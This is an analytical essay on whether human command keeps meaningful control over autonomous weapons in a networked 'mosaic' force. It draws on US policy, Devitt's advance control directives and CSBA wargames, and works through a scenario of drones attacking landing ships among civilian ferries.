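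In its 2018 paper, the United States objected that countries interpret "human control" differently and that weapons are too varied for a single standard of control. It also argued that existing treaties treat control as a means of protecting civilians, not as an end in itself. The complaint about interpretation is fair, but it applies at least as much to "appropriate". "Meaningful" control is a stricter standard only if someone defines the minimum level of control. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) tries to define it by setting out levels of control and using research on human reasoning to judge which can keep human control lawful.

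The word "control" does have one advantage for a mosaic force. Human Rights Watch prefers it because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The major might exercise excellent judgment at 1:30 a.m. but have lost control an hour later, when a ferry sails into the area and there is no radio link.

UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three widely accepted ways to control an autonomous weapon: limiting the weapon itself, limiting where it is used, and having people interact with it during use. Human command can impose both limits through the major's orders, but a mosaic force expects a lot of jamming, which threatens the interaction.

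### Has the major judged the attack?

One argument that mosaic command satisfies the directive is that the major decides so much. The major chooses to attack in mid-strait, sets the deadline, can forbid an attack until two drones have identified a ship, and decides which units the software may use. These choices may have more effect on who dies than the choice between two nearly identical landing ships. Clark and colleagues expect the software to free commanders from working out tactics against specific targets, which fits the American argument that automation can leave more time for judgment.

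The United States also argues that people can set when, where and how a weapon applies force without steering it continuously. Its paper compares an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fired at the same area. In another example, a weapon homes in on a type of radar signal that civilian objects generally do not emit. On this view, the major who limits the drones to one stretch of water and one type of ship has made the necessary judgment in advance.

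But both examples work because the limits exclude civilians. The headquarters complex is a military objective, and ferries do not carry air defense radars. The strait, however, is full of civilian ships, and a car ferry with a bow ramp can look much like a landing ship. Limits on area and type therefore leave the hardest part of the judgment there to the drone's recognition software.

The case against treating human command as appropriate judgment is that the major may not know which ship the force will strike, what weapon it will use, or what evidence it will rely on. A major who does not know the ship cannot weigh the danger to a particular ferry beside it. If the weapon is unknown, the major cannot tell whether a crew will make a final check of the target. Without the evidence, the major cannot tell whether two drones identified the target independently or one copied the other's mistake.

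The same American paper partly supports this objection. It says the commander must make the legal judgments the law of war requires, including whether expected civilian harm would be excessive. It adds that an attack on an authorized target can become unintended if the facts change significantly after the authorization, as when a cease-fire is declared. Similarly, a commander who approves a plan at 1:30 a.m. cannot account for a ferry that changes course at 2:25.

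Requiring a person to look at every ship would not eliminate mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) makes a soldier's case for human judgment while acknowledging in the title how badly it can fail. The objection to the major's approval holds even if people are no more accurate than software, because no one can judge facts they do not have.

The major's approval is probably enough for an attack on eight ships that cameras have kept in view, with crewed launchers and no ferries nearby. It is a much weaker basis for a search by armed drones through mixed traffic, and weaker still if the software may replace the launchers with drones without further approval, because that removes a choice the major made partly to protect the ferries.

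### Could commanders make the judgment in advance?

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way to keep human judgment in attacks where no one can intervene because events move too fast or the system is out of contact. Before a deployment, a commander would write an "advance control directive", a binding record of what an autonomous system may do and in which circumstances. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

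The commander would prepare the document with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with experience of similar operations. In simulation, they would slow down fast events so people could think through each decision, and speed up long, uneventful patrols so people stayed alert. The document would describe the system, its operating conditions and permitted missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, and the records the system must keep. During the mission, the system would compare what it found with the situations in the document, then give the commander a record of its actions once contact returned.

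For the armed drones in the strait, such a document might allow attacks on tank landing ships only after two independent identifications, forbid them within 500 yards of an unidentified vessel, and end all permission to attack at 4 a.m. The commander would have had weeks rather than minutes to consider these limits. This improves on a hurried approval and fits the directive, which already calls for weapons to stay within limits that commanders intend.

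Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients cannot foresee every situation. War is also hard to foresee. She replies that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to fewer functions and do not reconsider the agreement. They may therefore follow it more reliably, but that does not help in situations the agreement does not cover.

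Devitt's document describes one capability and its expected use, but in a mosaic force the control system may combine that capability with sensors no one considered. The commander may also change. If jamming puts two armed drones under the captain up the coast, the captain inherits limits that someone else wrote. Devitt suggests that senior commanders should understand the directive for each autonomous capability under them and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. The captain would need to do the same for drones that arrived ten minutes ago, at night and without a staff.

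The proposal would work better if the document traveled with each weapon and the control system could not loosen its restrictions. The captain could then add others, such as a smaller area, but could not give the drones a new type of target. Devitt also borrows the medical idea of informed consent. A commander who signs after receiving only part of the relevant information has not made a free decision, so the signature alone would not make the commander morally responsible.

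### What the CSBA wargames found

Clark and colleagues tried out human command in three wargames set around 2035. In the first, a US force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported the Congolese government against forces backed by a great power. In the second, a regional power attacked US allies. In the third and hardest, the US force had to weaken a network of enemy radars, aircraft and missiles based in Tanzania and Kenya.

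In each game, one team planned with traditional forces and methods while another used a mosaic force of roughly equal overall capability. The mosaic team had a command cell, which set the strategy, and three planning cells, which each received a third of the mosaic units and used a simple computer version of the control system. Each turn represented about two to six hours of fighting. The organizers scripted the enemy's actions, though they could adjust them, and used a model to calculate the results.

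The games tested five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can trust the software's plans | Players quickly accepted the software and most of its plans | The software was very simple |
| More complex forces will impair the enemy's decisions | The mosaic force was more complex, but its effect on the enemy remained unknown | No live enemy team |
| Commanders can carry out more actions at once | The mosaic team did, though the gap narrowed in the third game | The mosaic team had more people |
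| Decisions will be faster | The mosaic cells planned faster and more consistently | The traditional team had no comparable planning tool |
| Commanders can follow their strategy more closely | In the third game, only the mosaic team achieved its objective | A model and a largely scripted enemy determined the results |

The result on speed is fairly convincing. Players regarded the software's plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them, while the traditional team had to assign forces and work out tactics by hand. In the third game, the traditional team took so long over its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth. But earlier in that game, it had partly caught up in the number of actions by leaving more of the tactics to subordinate crews. Some of the mosaic team's advantage may therefore have come from delegating details, which commanders can also do with people.

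The result on trust is the most relevant to human judgment. Players tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues attribute this to the game's software, which lacked the modeling and simulation of a real control system and used extremely simplified descriptions of the units, leaving a skeptical player little to examine.

Players could change the priorities, the estimate of the enemy or the preference for crewed units, then see how the plans changed, which helped them understand the software. They often questioned plans with unfamiliar combinations of units, asking which communications a plan needed, how the units would move and why each unit was necessary, but the software could not explain this. This suggests that people check a plan more carefully when it looks strange, so a conventional-looking plan based on a mistaken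 identification might get the least attention.

The software also gave each plan a single score, which players used to choose among the three plans. The score combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the commander's criteria. In the strait, danger to ferries would affect such a score only if the major had included it in the task. A major who chose the plan with the highest score could therefore be approving it for reasons unrelated to the ferries.

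The games show that people can work with a control system of this kind and will readily let it choose forces and tactics. They do not show that the players' trust was justified, because none of the five hypotheses concerned attacks on the wrong target or whether players would notice a bad plan. A more realistic control system could improve judgment by giving commanders more to examine, or weaken it by giving them better reasons to assume the software was right. In the Air Force's later DASH experiments, software produced plans much faster than people could, which makes the question more pressing but does not answer it. A useful next game would include some deliberately flawed plans and count how many of them commanders rejected.

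### What the major would need to know and be able to stop

The directive's interface requirements are a practical starting point. They are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. An interface must show which actions fall to operators and which to the system, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off (1.2.a(3)). These rules are written for operators of weapon systems, so they may not cover the major's planning screen, but a mosaic force that took human judgment seriously would apply them there anyway.

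Before approving the plan, the major would then see which decisions no person would make. "Launcher 2 attacks landing ship" doesn't specify whether the crew or the software picks the ship. The screen would need to show that, along with pictures of the selected ships or the exact description the weapons would search for. It would also need to show which sensors supplied each identification, how old the information was, and how often the software had confused ferries with landing ships in tests. If the plan allowed armed drones to replace the launchers, the screen would need to show that too and let the major forbid it.

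After approval, paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) still requires a weapon to end the engagement or obtain more input if it cannot keep to the limits its commanders and operators intend. This protects the ferries only if the major's intentions reach the weapon in a form it can use. The order "Stop the landing ships before 4 a.m." sets a deadline but contains no instructions about civilian ships. If it also set a minimum distance from unidentified vessels, the drones could check that limit even without a radio link.

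The major also needs to know how late each weapon can be recalled. A drone circling over the strait may be able to turn back at any moment, but a missile may be beyond recall once launched. If a cease-fire began at 3 a.m., a drone that had lost contact would not receive the order to stop and would keep looking for targets until its permission to attack expired. The major would therefore have to make the permission short enough to keep that risk acceptable. Permission that expired every 20 minutes unless renewed would be safer than permission until 4 a.m., but jamming could block a renewal and end the attack early.

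At 2:45 a.m., the software proposes using armed drones against the last three landing ships. The major could make a real decision with recent pictures, the ferries' positions and a working way to call the drones back. Checking these might take two or three minutes. If the ships will land sooner, the major has to decide whether to send the drones without the check, and the software should not make that choice by default.
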